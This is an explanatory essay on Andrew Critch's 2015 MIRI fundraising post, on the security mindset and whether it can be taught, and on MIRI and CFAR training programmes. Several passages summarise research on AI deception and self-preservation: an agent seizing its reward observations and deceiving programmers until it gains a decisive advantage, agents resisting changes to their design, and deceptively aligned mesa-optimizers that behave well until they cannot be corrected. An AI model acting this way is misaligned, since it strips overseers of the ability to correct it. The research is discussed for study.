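# Andrew Critch's 2015 case for scaling MIRI's methods

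## What Critch argued in December 2015

*The need to scale MIRI's methods* is a short post that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published on its blog on 23 December 2015. It excerpts a longer essay by Andrew Critch, a mathematician who had joined MIRI's research staff that September. Critch argued that AI researchers were adopting MIRI's conclusions about the dangers of advanced AI, but not the habit behind them of looking for flaws in proposed safety solutions. He wanted donors to help MIRI grow so that this habit would keep pace with the money coming into the field.

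In 2015, MIRI did mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of ensuring that AI systems smarter than humans pursue goals that are good for humans. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) organized MIRI's research agenda around three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying goals worth pursuing, and getting the agent to help its programmers correct their mistakes instead of resisting them. Much of this work, which MIRI came to call agent foundations, is abstract. For example, one problem is how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent.

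Critch finished a doctorate in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2013. While a student, he co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on techniques for making better decisions. He later worked as an algorithmic stock trader at Jane Street Capital. MIRI announced his hiring in *Final fundraiser day* (2015) and said it hoped his enthusiasm would get more of the AI community excited about its area of research.

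### Money and attention in 2015

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about AI that exceeds human intelligence and the dangers it could bring. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a volunteer-run nonprofit that started the same year, brought researchers and industry leaders to San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. FLI's *2015 a year in review* puts attendance at about 80. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk as speakers in a session on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, were on the panel.

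Musk then gave FLI $10 million to distribute as research grants. Nearly 300 applicants competed, and 37 projects won funding, including one from MIRI. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that added $1,186,000, praised the variety of the winning projects, which ranged from the economic effects of AI to human control of autonomous weapons. In December, Musk and others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit with $1 billion in pledges, just as NIPS, the big machine learning conference, held a symposium on AI's effects on society.

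### From new grants to a larger MIRI

In *MIRI needs funding to scale with other AI safety programs*, Critch was pleased about the new AI safety money and much of the work it paid for. He wrote that most academics who apply for a grant have already decided what to research, and they fit their plans to the grant programme's description. He thought this freedom was very valuable for science in general, but he worried that if all the new money paid for research that was going to happen anyway, AI safety could become a fad, and nobody would have worked on the hardest parts of the problem.

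Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had a related concern that summer. In *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser*, Soares (2015) feared that the new momentum might go entirely into short-term projects such as making drones and driverless cars safer. Critch's complaint was about method. He thought a project about superintelligence could still fall short if the people on it only worked on problems that somebody else had found.

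He described this as a difference between two mental movements. Someone in what he called maker mode hears of a safety problem and tries to solve it. Someone in breaker mode hears of a safety solution and thinks, "let me try to see how it's broken". Critch equated breaker mode with the "security mindset" described by security expert Bruce Schneier, and he credited it with leading MIRI to notice AI safety problems in the first place.

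The agent foundations agenda has a small example of this. If a designer rewards an AI according to what it observes, a very capable agent may do best by seizing control of its own observations so that they always show a high score. An obvious fix is to punish the agent whenever it tries, and someone in maker mode could easily have stopped there. Soares and Fallenstein objected that the punishment would only give the agent a reason to deceive and placate its programmers until it had a decisive advantage.

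MIRI also had a way to find problems that nobody had posed yet. Soares (2015), in *MIRI's Approach*, described it as asking what would still be impossible if the task were far easier. Suppose a programmer had a computer the size of Jupiter and a simple goal, to make the universe contain as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program. The known brute-force method runs through possible models of the world, keeps those that fit the observations so far, and takes the actions they predict will score highest. It never examines what the models contain, so it can only pursue a score that comes in through a sensor. To maximize diamond, the program would have to find the carbon atoms in its model of the world and count the right bonds, and keep doing so after it learned that atoms are made of smaller things. More computing power would not help with any of this, which made it a research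 problem for MIRI.

Critch's boldest claim was that "almost no one except for MIRI" was taking the lead in formulating such neglected problems. His evidence was mostly personal. At NIPS he had heard machine learning experts discuss how to confine an AI and how to give it human values, subjects he had previously heard discussed only around MIRI and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford. More than half the time, people who asked about his research said it sounded like it would soon be very important. Only two years earlier, colleagues had often answered that a superintelligent machine would surely realise that harming humans was wrong. Opinion had changed, but he did not see the newcomers identifying new safety problems.

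A few days before Critch wrote, his MIRI colleague Benya Fallenstein started a five-hour meeting with him to re-rank the institute's research priorities, and Jessica Taylor and Scott Garrabrant soon joined them. They judged each problem by how direct and numerous its safety applications were and by how likely other approaches were to leave it unsolved. They all took part willingly, without defending pet projects. They also worked on safety full time, a step Critch thought "fewer than a dozen people in the world" had taken.

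Critch therefore concluded that MIRI had to grow along with the funding. Otherwise, he argued, the world would "copy-paste" MIRI's best impression of the problem as of 2014 and leave the self-critical method behind. The 2014 date matches MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, which came out exactly a year before the blog post. He thought some of the newcomers would likely switch into breaker mode and start finding new problems "within 5 years", but he did not want to lose five years of lead time waiting for them.

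MIRI reprinted the opening about the money and most of the closing section on its blog, but left out the passage on academics and their grants, the NIPS conversations, the five-hour meeting, the dozen full-time researchers and the five-year forecast. Without the passage on grants, the excerpt gives little reason to expect that the money would be misdirected. The missing forecast matters more, because Critch was warning of a delay of some years in the full essay, whereas a reader of the excerpt could easily think that the rest of the field might never learn the habit.

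### How well the argument holds

In December 2015, most of the money was still only promised. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put spending by groups working explicitly on existential risk from AI at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. The figures are rough, especially for companies, and rest on the assumption that FLI's grantees spent nothing until 2016. Most of the growth in 2015 came from MIRI itself and from the first involvement of industry. So MIRI was not yet falling behind when Critch wrote, but his worry about keeping pace was reasonable. A year later, its budget was $1.75 million, which was as much as MIRI and FHI together had spent in 2014 but only about a quarter of the new total.

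Open Philanthropy's view of the grants partly supports Critch. It thought it "fairly likely" that some of the winning projects would have found money elsewhere, though it doubted that this was true of most of them. Critch saw a danger in the variety of approaches, but Open Philanthropy wanted experts from many backgrounds to try different directions because it thought the field was too young for anyone to be confident about which ones would matter. That is a decent answer to Critch, who was himself worried about unknown unknowns. FLI also funded MIRI's approach through the programme, awarding the institute $250,000 over three years for agent foundations.

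*Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015) gives a second view of the same conference, although Krakovna co-founded FLI and helped to organise the symposium. She reported that Legg recommended research on the stability of an AI's goals, interrupting AI systems, containing them, and formalising thought experiments such as those in *Superintelligence*. Most of that was familiar from MIRI and FHI, as Critch would have predicted from his claim that hardly anyone outside MIRI was looking for new problems.

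But the machine learning researchers could find flaws when a subject interested them. Two of them applied breaker mode to the machine learning of the day in a discussion of interpretability, meaning how far people can understand what an AI system is doing. Yann LeCun of Facebook pointed out that systems with a reputation for transparency, such as decision trees, are not necessarily transparent, and Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft wanted a clearer definition before anyone drew conclusions. LeCun was less demanding about more advanced AI. Conn (2015) reports in *The AI Wars* that he told the symposium he could think of no reason to build a self-preservation instinct into a machine. Soares and Fallenstein had already argued that nobody would need to build it in, because an agent with almost any goal has an incentive to acquire resources and to resist changes to its design. It seems that the habit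 of looking for flaws was fairly common, but that few people were applying it to superintelligence.

MIRI's own work in 2015 was also more mixed than the five-hour meeting suggests. MIRI (2016) reviewed that year's research under the headings of its 2014 agenda, so much of the effort had gone into problems already on the agenda. Some of the work also involved disproving new ideas. Garrabrant proposed a conjecture on how to reason about what would have happened if an agent had chosen differently, he or others revised it, and Sam Eisenstat showed that both versions were false.

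The weakest step in the argument is the last one, from the need for people in breaker mode to the need for a bigger MIRI. If Critch was right that every approach to AI safety needs such people, then the field needed more of them, but they could have worked at universities or at DeepMind. Critch also wrote that other organisations should try different approaches "rather than perfectly copying MIRI's approach and research agenda". A bigger MIRI would help those organisations only if its researchers examined their proposals or taught their staff, and he did not explain how either would happen.

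The budget didn't make it obvious either. MIRI (2015) planned to spend about $1,825,000 a year, including $700,000 for its existing researchers, $150,000 for new ones and $250,000 for workshops, fellows programmes and other events. Other people were most likely to pick up the habit at these events. Most of an extra donation would have funded more agent foundations research, and MIRI expected to branch out into other approaches only if it raised $6 million. A donor could reasonably want more breakers but doubt that agenda. Open Philanthropy later gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about its research.

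Critch was also asking for money for his employer during a fundraiser. He was open about this, and he said he had turned down other jobs to work there, so his admiration was probably sincere. But nearly all the evidence about MIRI's culture was his own impression after less than four months. He had a second stake because he credited "CFAR alumni" with founding FLI and so with much of the year's success. CFAR (2017) confirmed that four of FLI's five founders had attended its workshops. But some of them had worked together before attending, and Krakovna guessed that they would most likely have taken on some project against existential risk anyway.

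### What the fundraiser brought in

The drive ran through December with four targets: $150,000 to hold steady, $450,000 to maintain MIRI's rate of growth, $1 million to grow faster, and $6 million to become a different kind of organisation. According to MIRI's *End-of-the-year fundraiser and grant successes* (2016), 175 donors gave $351,298. That was well above the $250,000 average for its winter drives over the previous five years, but about $100,000 short of the second target. Nobody can say how much of the total was due to Critch. The excerpts appeared eight days before the drive ended, and some unexpected matching donors also helped.

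MIRI entered 2016 with six full-time researchers, up from three a year earlier, and planned to expand to about ten. It had set that goal in the summer, before Critch started work. To sustain the plan, it needed close to $2 million a year by mid-2017. It raised about $1.3 million in 2015.

Money may not have been the main obstacle to growth, since MIRI also had to find or train suitable researchers. Soares had written in his summer appeal that funding limited MIRI's growth, and Critch promised more hires "if we can stay funded". But CFAR reported in 2017 that Soares thought the research team had been heavily short of talent from 2013 to 2016. He believed that if one of its researchers had not joined, MIRI would most likely have had a smaller team, not a different researcher.

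## The habit of looking for flaws, and whether it can be taught

MIRI was short of suitable researchers, so Critch's plan depended on whether people can learn breaker mode. If they can, a growing field can train its newcomers, but if breaker mode is mostly a talent, MIRI could only look for people who already had it.

Critch took the idea from computer security. In *The Security Mindset* (2008), Schneier recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to fill in with an address so that the company could mail the ants. The friend was surprised that ants came by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He had a similar reaction to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that people paint on their valuables to prove ownership. He thought it would be better to paint it on somebody else's valuables and then call the police.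 He wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, and that looking for ways things can fail doesn't come naturally to them.

Critch's post pointed readers to MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* (2013), in which Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, applied Schneier's idea to AI. Muehlhauser complained that people who wrote about the safety of advanced AI often asked how a solution would work instead of how it would fail. One proposal was an AI that is very good at prediction and only gives text answers, choosing whichever answer it predicts will achieve the user's goal. Viliam Bur pointed out a possible failure in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that he will certainly die soon. The AI has predicted that he will then kill himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

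Muehlhauser added that there was no sense in being infinitely sceptical. He also wrote that the security mindset was one of the traits MIRI looked for in potential hires, so in 2013 the institute was at least partly selecting for the habit.

### The password file

Yudkowsky developed the idea in more detail in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a computer security professional. Amber doesn't see why security needs special skills, since programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral answers that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input has about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, a random input has a chance of about 1 in 10²³⁰⁰ of causing trouble. Testing a billion random inputs a second would not find a bad one before the end of the universe,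 but an attacker who understands the program can search for one deliberately.

Coral thinks the attacker matters less than the optimization, meaning any process that systematically selects for particular outcomes. Yudkowsky uses this idea to extend the argument from computer security to AI. Nobody attacks the system in Bur's example, but its search for an effective answer still finds one its designers never imagined.

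The main example in the dialogue is a computer that checks its users' passwords. The simplest design keeps them in a file, and a programmer worried about thieves might hide that file in a protected part of the disk. This design assumes that nobody can read the file. Coral distrusts that assumption because the code protecting the file runs less often than the rest and is more likely to contain bugs, and because there may be a way to read the disk that bypasses it.

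Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and a thief can steal that as well. Amber proposes hiding the key in a second place with its own protective code, so that the thief has to steal two things. Coral asks why Amber doesn't use seven keys in seven places.

A thief who has found two of the seven keys has probably discovered a flaw that lets them read the disk directly, and can use it to read the other five. The chance of finding all seven is therefore close to the chance that such a flaw exists. If the hiding places were independent and the thief had a one in ten chance of finding each key, the chance of finding all seven would be one in ten million. Extra keys can even make things worse, since the code that hides the fourth key may contain the bug that lets the thief in.

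Coral's own solution is to stop storing passwords. The computer runs each one through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and keeps only the result. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what the user types and compares the two results. A thief who reads the file gets nothing that the system will accept as a password. Security no longer depends on the assumption that nobody can read the file, and no hidden key can reveal the passwords because even the computer can't recover them.

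Other assumptions could still fail. The hash might have a secret weakness, a user might choose "password", or a thief might read a password from memory just after the user types it. So Coral would still protect the file as a second line of defence. She would also salt the hashes, mixing extra data into each password before hashing it, to make weak passwords harder to crack.

Amber imagines attacks and blocks each one, which Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia. Coral's approach, which the dialogue ends up calling deep security, is harder. She looks for the assumptions on which the system's safety rests and tries to do without them. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI system that might improve itself overnight while nobody is watching. He would have the system measure its own improvement and suspend itself past a set limit until a programmer has checked it, so that its safety doesn't depend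 on anyone correctly guessing how fast it will improve.

He also borrowed a case from Princeton CITP's *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a blog post that responded to Schneier's essay. Companies were sending email from made-up addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. The man who registered it received their customers' replies and bounced messages, some containing bank details. An ordinary paranoid might have considered this attack and dismissed it as unlikely, while someone with deep security would have noticed the assumption that replies go nowhere and changed the address anyway.

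Critch didn't divide the skill in two, and breaker mode as he described it fits ordinary paranoia well enough. If Yudkowsky is right, people could learn breaker mode and still respond to each flaw by adding another hidden key.

### The evidence on teaching

Schneier thought it "far easier" to teach someone cryptography or safecracking than a security mindset, and he wondered how much of it was innate. He gave no data for this, but he was writing about a course that tried to teach it. Tadayoshi Kohno, a professor at the University of Washington, had his undergraduates post security reviews of everyday things such as traffic lights, smart pill boxes and dorm rooms. One student noticed that a car dealership had returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name, and she speculated about how a thief could use this. Schneier thought people could quibble with her analysis, but that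 the important thing was to notice the problem and question it. He was more hopeful about practice than about teaching, and said that anyone can practise by looking at the world as an attacker would.

*Teaching the Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2012) discusses an exercise in which two professors told the 20 students in a cyberwarfare course to cheat on a test that asked them to write down the first 100 digits of pi from memory. Anyone caught would fail, but the professors caught nobody. One student handed in a sheet that he had written beforehand, and another learned ten digits and made up the rest, guessing correctly that the professors wouldn't check them all.

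The professors claimed that such exercises teach students to evaluate a system and that the lesson lasts. Alan Kaminsky, a computer science professor, objected in the comments that they had no data. He wanted them to take 20 students who had done the exercise and 20 who had not, have them all build a secure system a year later, and compare the results. He doubted they would differ. Another commenter replied that almost any single lesson would fail such a test. That's fair, but it doesn't show whether a whole course works.

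There has been little research since then. *The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) reported that the mindset had no common definition and that little was known about how it develops. Based on interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having it, the paper divided the mindset into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them for flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter. These parts develop in different ways, so some may be easier to teach than others. The professionals also mentioned downsides, including strain on their mental health and tension at work.

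Young and Krishnamurthi (2021) report more encouraging results for beginners in *Early Post-Secondary Student Performance of Adversarial Thinking*. They studied an accelerated introductory course at Brown University with about 120 students, most of whom had little or no training in security. One assignment was to fool a plagiarism detector without changing the meaning of a text. Of the 25 answers they sampled, 13 described experiments and reflected on them. Some students replaced letters with lookalike characters that a computer reads as different, a trick that attackers use in fake web addresses. Another assignment asked how combining many people's opinions could go wrong, and 22 of 25 answers showed an understanding of other people's aims or of unintended uses. One student described how a few hyperactive users could skew a site's recommendations for everyone else.

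This suggests that many bright students are capable of ordinary paranoia. But Brown is highly selective, and without a comparison group the study can't show that the course made anyone better at it. Students also showed little sign of applying lessons from one task to the next. Only two of the 99 answers sampled from the first four assignments referred to earlier homework.

The students were also answering questions that showed them where to look. Yudkowsky sees an important difference between people who spontaneously ask how their own cipher might break and people who wait to be prompted. Critch likewise complained that newcomers to AI safety waited to be prompted. *Understanding phishing discussions on Stack Overflow and Information Security Stack Exchange* found that developers on the two sites readily questioned assumptions and thought like attackers. But people who discuss phishing have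 already decided to think about attacks.

Nobody in this literature has tested a way to teach deep security. Yudkowsky's dialogue recommends exercises such as the pi exam for ordinary paranoia. Its one suggestion for deep security is to write down why a system is safe using only neutral facts. Coral wants statements like "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" and "no attacker can make more than a trillion tries", rather than "nobody can guess the password". A password with 50 bits of entropy is about as hard to guess as the results of 50 coin flips. Those can land in about 1.1 quadrillion ways, so a trillion guesses would have roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of success.

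Coral supports the limit on tries with three further assumptions: the system enforces a second between attempts, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 simultaneous connections. Together these allow roughly 800 billion tries, and a programmer can ask whether each assumption is believable. When Amber asks if this trains a deep security mindset, Coral says "Maaaybe?" and admits that she is guessing.

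### Why one adviser is not enough

A second dialogue, Yudkowsky's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), is about what happens when only some people on a project have the skill. Amber has invested in a company that raised $100 million to build drones that buy and sell goods. She worries that people will trick the drones into handing over money. Mr Topaz, who runs the project, replies that of course nobody will program them to give money to just anyone. Amber asks Coral to give him a few tips.

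Coral thinks this is hopeless, because Topaz pictures only the system working as he intends, and an adviser would have to win an argument with him over every precaution that took time or money. For a new secure operating system, she would want three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, one of them a cofounder. Topaz could not easily hire such people, because leaders who lack the mindset have trouble recognising it in others and are likely to pick somebody who merely talks a lot about safety.

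Amber says that raising the chance of success from 0% to 10% would still be worth a lot. Coral answers that good advice multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1 and her tips improve them fivefold, they are still 200,000 to 1, and the probability has risen from 0.0001% to 0.0005%. The same fivefold improvement would raise a project's chance of success from 15% to about 47%. The numbers are invented, but they give a reason to help people who already half understand the problem before trying to convert someone like Topaz.

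This is a difficulty for Critch's case. Even with ten researchers, MIRI would have had less authority over a university group or an AI company than an adviser employed there. On Yudkowsky's account, it would matter much more whether the people running those projects had the habit of looking for flaws themselves.

A whole field has some advantages over Topaz's company, though. Most programmers who hash passwords could not have invented the method, and they use it because it is standard. Yudkowsky asks ordinary paranoids to learn the deep ideas that others have already found. A small institute could therefore influence many projects by finding and publishing one such idea, without teaching everyone to think like Coral. But Coral's warning about Topaz also applies here. A new kind of system has no standard practices to look up, so MIRI would first have had to discover the equivalent of password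 hashing.

Organisations can also learn. A commenter on the second dialogue described a medical equipment company that made one of its development managers head of security. He hired consultants, went to training courses and hacker conferences, and after some years could judge the consultants' work and recruit real experts. At another company, the security staff got fed up with having no influence and left. The commenter warned that this way of learning fails if every company tries it at once, because the newcomers end up talking to each other. That is a better argument for a bigger MIRI than the one Critch gave, because a field that fills up with newcomers needs enough experienced people for them to learn from.

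### Objections to the two kinds of skill

One reader, who had recently taken a university class in computer security, thought that ordinary paranoia and deep security lie on one continuum. Exam scores in the class had a single peak, whereas a skill that people either have or lack might produce two. The reader had also worked at a company whose site was hacked because an engineer used the standard print function instead of the safer one the rules required. A simple search of the code would have found the mistake. The reader thought that most organisations fail because they don't bother with even ordinary paranoia, and that lists of security principles, which Yudkowsky dismissed as platitudes, would do a lot of good.

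The exam scores are weak evidence, since an exam mostly tests what the class has covered. But Yudkowsky's evidence that many people can't learn deep security is no better. It consists largely of his impressions and of websites that require a punctuation mark in every password. He acknowledged that the categories are fuzzy and that talent "vastly benefits from training and practice". Another reader defended him, saying he had wanted to bring a hypothesis to people's attention rather than argue for it in detail.

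The first reader's other example was PayPal, which started out not expecting fraud to be a problem and then succeeded largely because it became good at fighting fraud. This counts against Coral's claim that a project without the right founder is doomed. But a payments company can lose some money to fraud, study what happened and improve. Coral accepts that fixing bugs as they turn up is sensible for software that can't destroy anything important. Critch was worried about superintelligence, where there might be no chance to learn from the first serious failure.

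### Whether AI resembles computer security

A more basic objection is that computer security may be the wrong model for AI. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), the alignment researcher Quintin Pope argued that machine learning is a strange domain of its own. He pointed out that one can swap neighbouring layers of a language model and lose little performance, or double a model's size and find that training still works. Cryptographic systems break much more easily. For example, a salt is nearly useless if a programmer adds it after hashing a password instead of before.

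Pope also argued that training an AI to have good values usually involves no adversary. A defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt. Without an adversary, a training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time keeps that success rate, and he considered such a method very close to a full solution. He accepted that users attack AI systems after release, but noted that ChatGPT was not trying to jailbreak itself. He also conceded that a badly misaligned AI would be an adversary, but said it could not sabotage the research that came before it. He joked about a parenting book on how to "provably ensure" that children have exactly the intended goals.

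The point about layers is weaker than it looks, because it is evidence that a model's performance survives rough treatment, not that its values would. The risk implied by the 99% figure also depends on how often developers use the method. If each use had an independent 1% chance of producing a dangerous AI, a hundred uses would have about a 63% chance of producing at least one. A commenter on Pope's post took up the parenting joke and said that raising intelligent, independent children does benefit from a security mindset. Teachers, for instance, have to choose their examples carefully so that students infer the right rule.

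*AI safety mindset*, an article on the website LessWrong, answers the point about adversaries more directly. It says that designing a smarter-than-human AI not to become an adversary strains designers in much the same way as defending against one. Pope also wanted to avoid creating hostile AI, but he thought this was much easier than Yudkowsky did. So they disagreed mainly about how likely training is to go wrong, which an analogy can't settle. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) made a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's later book with Soares, saying that it relied on parables and analogies where they had expected evidence.

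In *Attacking Machine Learning Systems*, Schneier (2023) compared research on attacking machine learning to the code-breaking research of the 1990s, when little was known and newcomers had plenty to publish. He warned that clever mathematical attacks make good papers, but that most real attackers will probably get in through ordinary insecure software.

Critch's argument depends less on the analogy than Yudkowsky's does. Someone who agrees with Pope that training has no adversary can still ask how a proposed training method might fail. Bur found the flaw in the text-only predictor without assuming that anyone was attacking it.

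## How MIRI and CFAR recruited and trained researchers, 2015 to 2019

When Critch wrote his post, MIRI already had a programme that might pass its habits on to other people. In July 2015, five months earlier, CFAR ran and MIRI funded the first MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a three-week retreat for people who wanted to do technical research on AI alignment. It was a last-minute idea, and the organisers would run it only if they found at least 14 good participants. They thought they could not have planned it a year earlier, because mathematicians had only recently started to take an interest in AI risk. The programme was therefore a response to the change in opinion that Critch later described.

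### The summer programme

MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* gives the timetable for the second year. Fourteen people attended for 16 days in June, including undergraduates, startup founders and assistant professors. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat and a rest day, then took a two-day course in MIRI's research agenda. For the next three days they did research together, much as at MIRI's research workshops. After another day off, the last three days mixed forecasting practice, private conversations with MIRI researchers, discussions of the security mindset, and planning for later work.

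The timetable therefore included the habit Critch wanted to spread, as one of several activities over three days. MIRI said the main purpose was to teach problem-solving skills and mathematical intuitions and to give a crash course in its current projects. That is closer to spreading MIRI's agenda than its method. Still, people may learn a habit better by working beside those who have it than by discussing it. The research days gave participants a chance to learn it that way, though MIRI didn't report whether they did.

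The programmes' stated aims later moved closer to Critch's. For the fifth programme, in August 2019, CFAR and MIRI wanted participants to practise noticing "where the dots don't actually connect" and to evaluate proposed alignment schemes for themselves. They also wanted to produce thinkers who can "locate a good question", an ability Critch had found missing in the newcomers of 2015.

MIRI also tried to reach established researchers. In 2016 it held a 22-day colloquium with the Future of Humanity Institute, which drew over 50 people from 25 institutions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the opening talk, and Critch also spoke. Some discussions were about AI agents that manipulate the source of their own reward, a danger already discussed in the agent foundations agenda. The colloquium let MIRI examine other people's proposals without hiring them. But attendees thought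 it needed more structure, and MIRI decided to make future events shorter and more focused.

### What the recruits reported

MIRI gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme. It was still small enough in 2017 for even one recruit to make a difference, and that year it also hired an engineer, Nick Tarleton, who had spent that first programme studying the consequences of goals proposed for AI systems.

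Scott Garrabrant was probably the most valuable of them. He had a year left of a doctorate in mathematics and was choosing between MIRI and a postdoctoral job in combinatorics. After the programme he finished the doctorate in five months and joined MIRI in December 2015. He led its work on logical induction, a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. Soares considered this MIRI's most important result in five years. But Garrabrant had made progress on MIRI's problems before he attended, and he guessed that without the programme he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken the postdoctoral job instead.

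Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a graduate student in logic, had assumed he needed several more years of study before he could contribute. The programme convinced him he didn't need to wait for permission, and he became a MIRI research associate.

Both stories come from the case studies that CFAR published in January 2017. CFAR picked alumni who were already doing relevant work, so the studies leave out anyone who attended and then went back to an ordinary job. It also collected the alumni's guesses about what they would have done without CFAR, which are uncertain. Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher, thought CFAR had raised his chance of working at MIRI from about 30% to about 60%, but he didn't expect to be well calibrated on such questions.

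Soares estimated that 5 to 10% of MIRI's research output came from what its staff had gained from CFAR. For a team of six, that is about the output of one additional half-time researcher. Most of the MIRI stories are about career decisions, motivation and productivity. They suggest that CFAR helped MIRI recruit people and make them more productive, but they provide little evidence that it taught anyone to find flaws in safety proposals.

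### The maze and the green arrow

The best example of newcomers developing a neglected problem came from the 2018 programme. CFAR and MIRI called it the AI Summer Fellows Program that year and planned it for 27 June to 14 July, with 20 to 24 participants. One of them was Evan Hubinger, an undergraduate who was a programming intern at MIRI. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI* (2020), he recalled that people there were talking about "optimization daemons". They worried that training a model for some objective might not produce a model that is trying to achieve it. Hubinger and some of the others investigated this and wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019).

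Machine learning adjusts a model until its behaviour scores well on some measure, but this doesn't mean the model's goal is to score well. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger illustrated this with a maze. Suppose a researcher trains a model on small mazes, always with a green arrow at the exit, and rewards it for getting to the exit. The researcher then gives it larger mazes with the arrow somewhere in the middle. The model may lack the skill to solve them. It may solve them and go to the exit. Or it may solve them and go to the arrow, in which case it has kept its skill but is using it for the wrong goal. Testing the model on more of the small mazes would not have revealed this, because the arrow and the exit are in the same place there.

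Hubinger and his co-authors introduced terms for describing the problem. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that searches through plans or actions for those that score highly on some objective. Outer alignment is the familiar task of choosing a training objective that matches what people want. Inner alignment is the task of getting the model's own objective to match the training objective.

They also argued that training might produce such models. Training can tune a model's responses to each situation, or it can give the model a general ability to search for a good action. They measured both in bits of optimization, where each bit halves the remaining options. Let P be the total number of bits that training can supply, N the number of situations that each need a different response, and f(x) the number of bits needed to build a search that provides x bits. Each situation then gets (P − f(x))/N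 + x bits.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that P is 1,000 bits and a search worth 20 bits in each situation uses 400 of them. With ten situations, a model without search gets 100 bits in each, while a model with search gets 60 + 20 = 80. With 100 situations, the model without search gets 10 bits in each and the model with search gets 6 + 20 = 26, so the model with search does better. Hubinger and colleagues admitted that this toy model makes many questionable assumptions, but it suggests that more varied training favours models that search.

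The most worrying case in the paper is deceptive alignment. A model whose goal is to collect green arrows might infer that training will change it if it goes to them. It would then have a reason to go to the exits until nobody can correct it, then start collecting arrows, so good behaviour during training would be poor evidence of a good goal.

This is an excellent example of breaker mode. The fellows had found an assumption behind many safety proposals, which is the first step in Yudkowsky's deep security, although they could not yet do without that assumption. They also criticized MIRI's own attempt to define an objective that would make an AI accept correction, pointing out that a system trained on such an objective might not adopt it.

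The fellows built on earlier work. Yudkowsky had written about optimization daemons, and Paul Christiano, a researcher at OpenAI, had raised similar concerns. MIRI (2017) listed "subagent avoidance" among its research areas, meaning avoiding the risk that an optimizing process builds subprocesses with goals of their own. The fellows added clear definitions and a long analysis of when the problem might arise. They called their work speculative and thought that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

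It is also hard to say how much the training contributed. Hubinger had been reading LessWrong since before college, and Garrabrant, one of his co-authors, was on MIRI's staff. Still, the episode is a strong example for Critch's case, because newcomers took a neglected problem that a few insiders had been discussing and turned it into something other researchers could work on.

### CFAR's turn to AI safety

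In December 2016 CFAR announced a new focus on AI safety, for reasons much like Critch's. It thought the number of people who endorsed AI safety mattered less than "our collective epistemology", or how well people reason, alone and together. It distrusted any "spreadable viewpoint" that people pass on without the reasoning behind it, so it proposed to work on the reasoning itself. It hoped to reach AI researchers and graduate students, effective altruists choosing careers, and people seriously interested in rationality.

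Some of its supporters objected. A lawyer who had attended one of CFAR's first camps said he would probably stop donating. He thought that if the staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who worried about AI, they would be tempted to discover and teach only ways of reasoning that supported the worry. He also doubted that anyone could check the results, because trainers of AI safety researchers have no measure like the temperature, which people who want to slow global warming can look at. Another reader feared that participants would feel pressure to accept the importance of AI safety without thinking it through.

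A defender of the change replied that people can plan together more easily when they know everyone in the group is committed to the same cause. CFAR promised to continue its general workshops, partly because it valued an independent community and partly because it needed the income. It doubted there was enough money or staff for a separate organisation devoted to rationality alone.

The lawyer's worry is especially relevant to breaker mode, because people who learn to look for flaws should be free to find them in their teachers' views. MIRI both funded the summer programme and recruited from it, which could easily have discouraged participants from doing so. Hubinger is a counterexample, because he joined MIRI in 2019 but worked on aligning AI built by scaling up existing machine learning, which many of his colleagues thought very unlikely to succeed. But he is only one case, and people who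 disagreed more strongly may not have applied.

A staff member who was leaving around 2018 later recalled that CFAR spent most of its effort from 2015 to 2018 on work other than recruiting for MIRI. It ran a few programmes to steer people towards MIRI, and it looked out for promising people at its ordinary workshops. The balance changed with AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a series of workshops that began as a fairly independent project of some CFAR staff and grew into one of CFAR's two or three main activities.

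### Short workshops and a field guide

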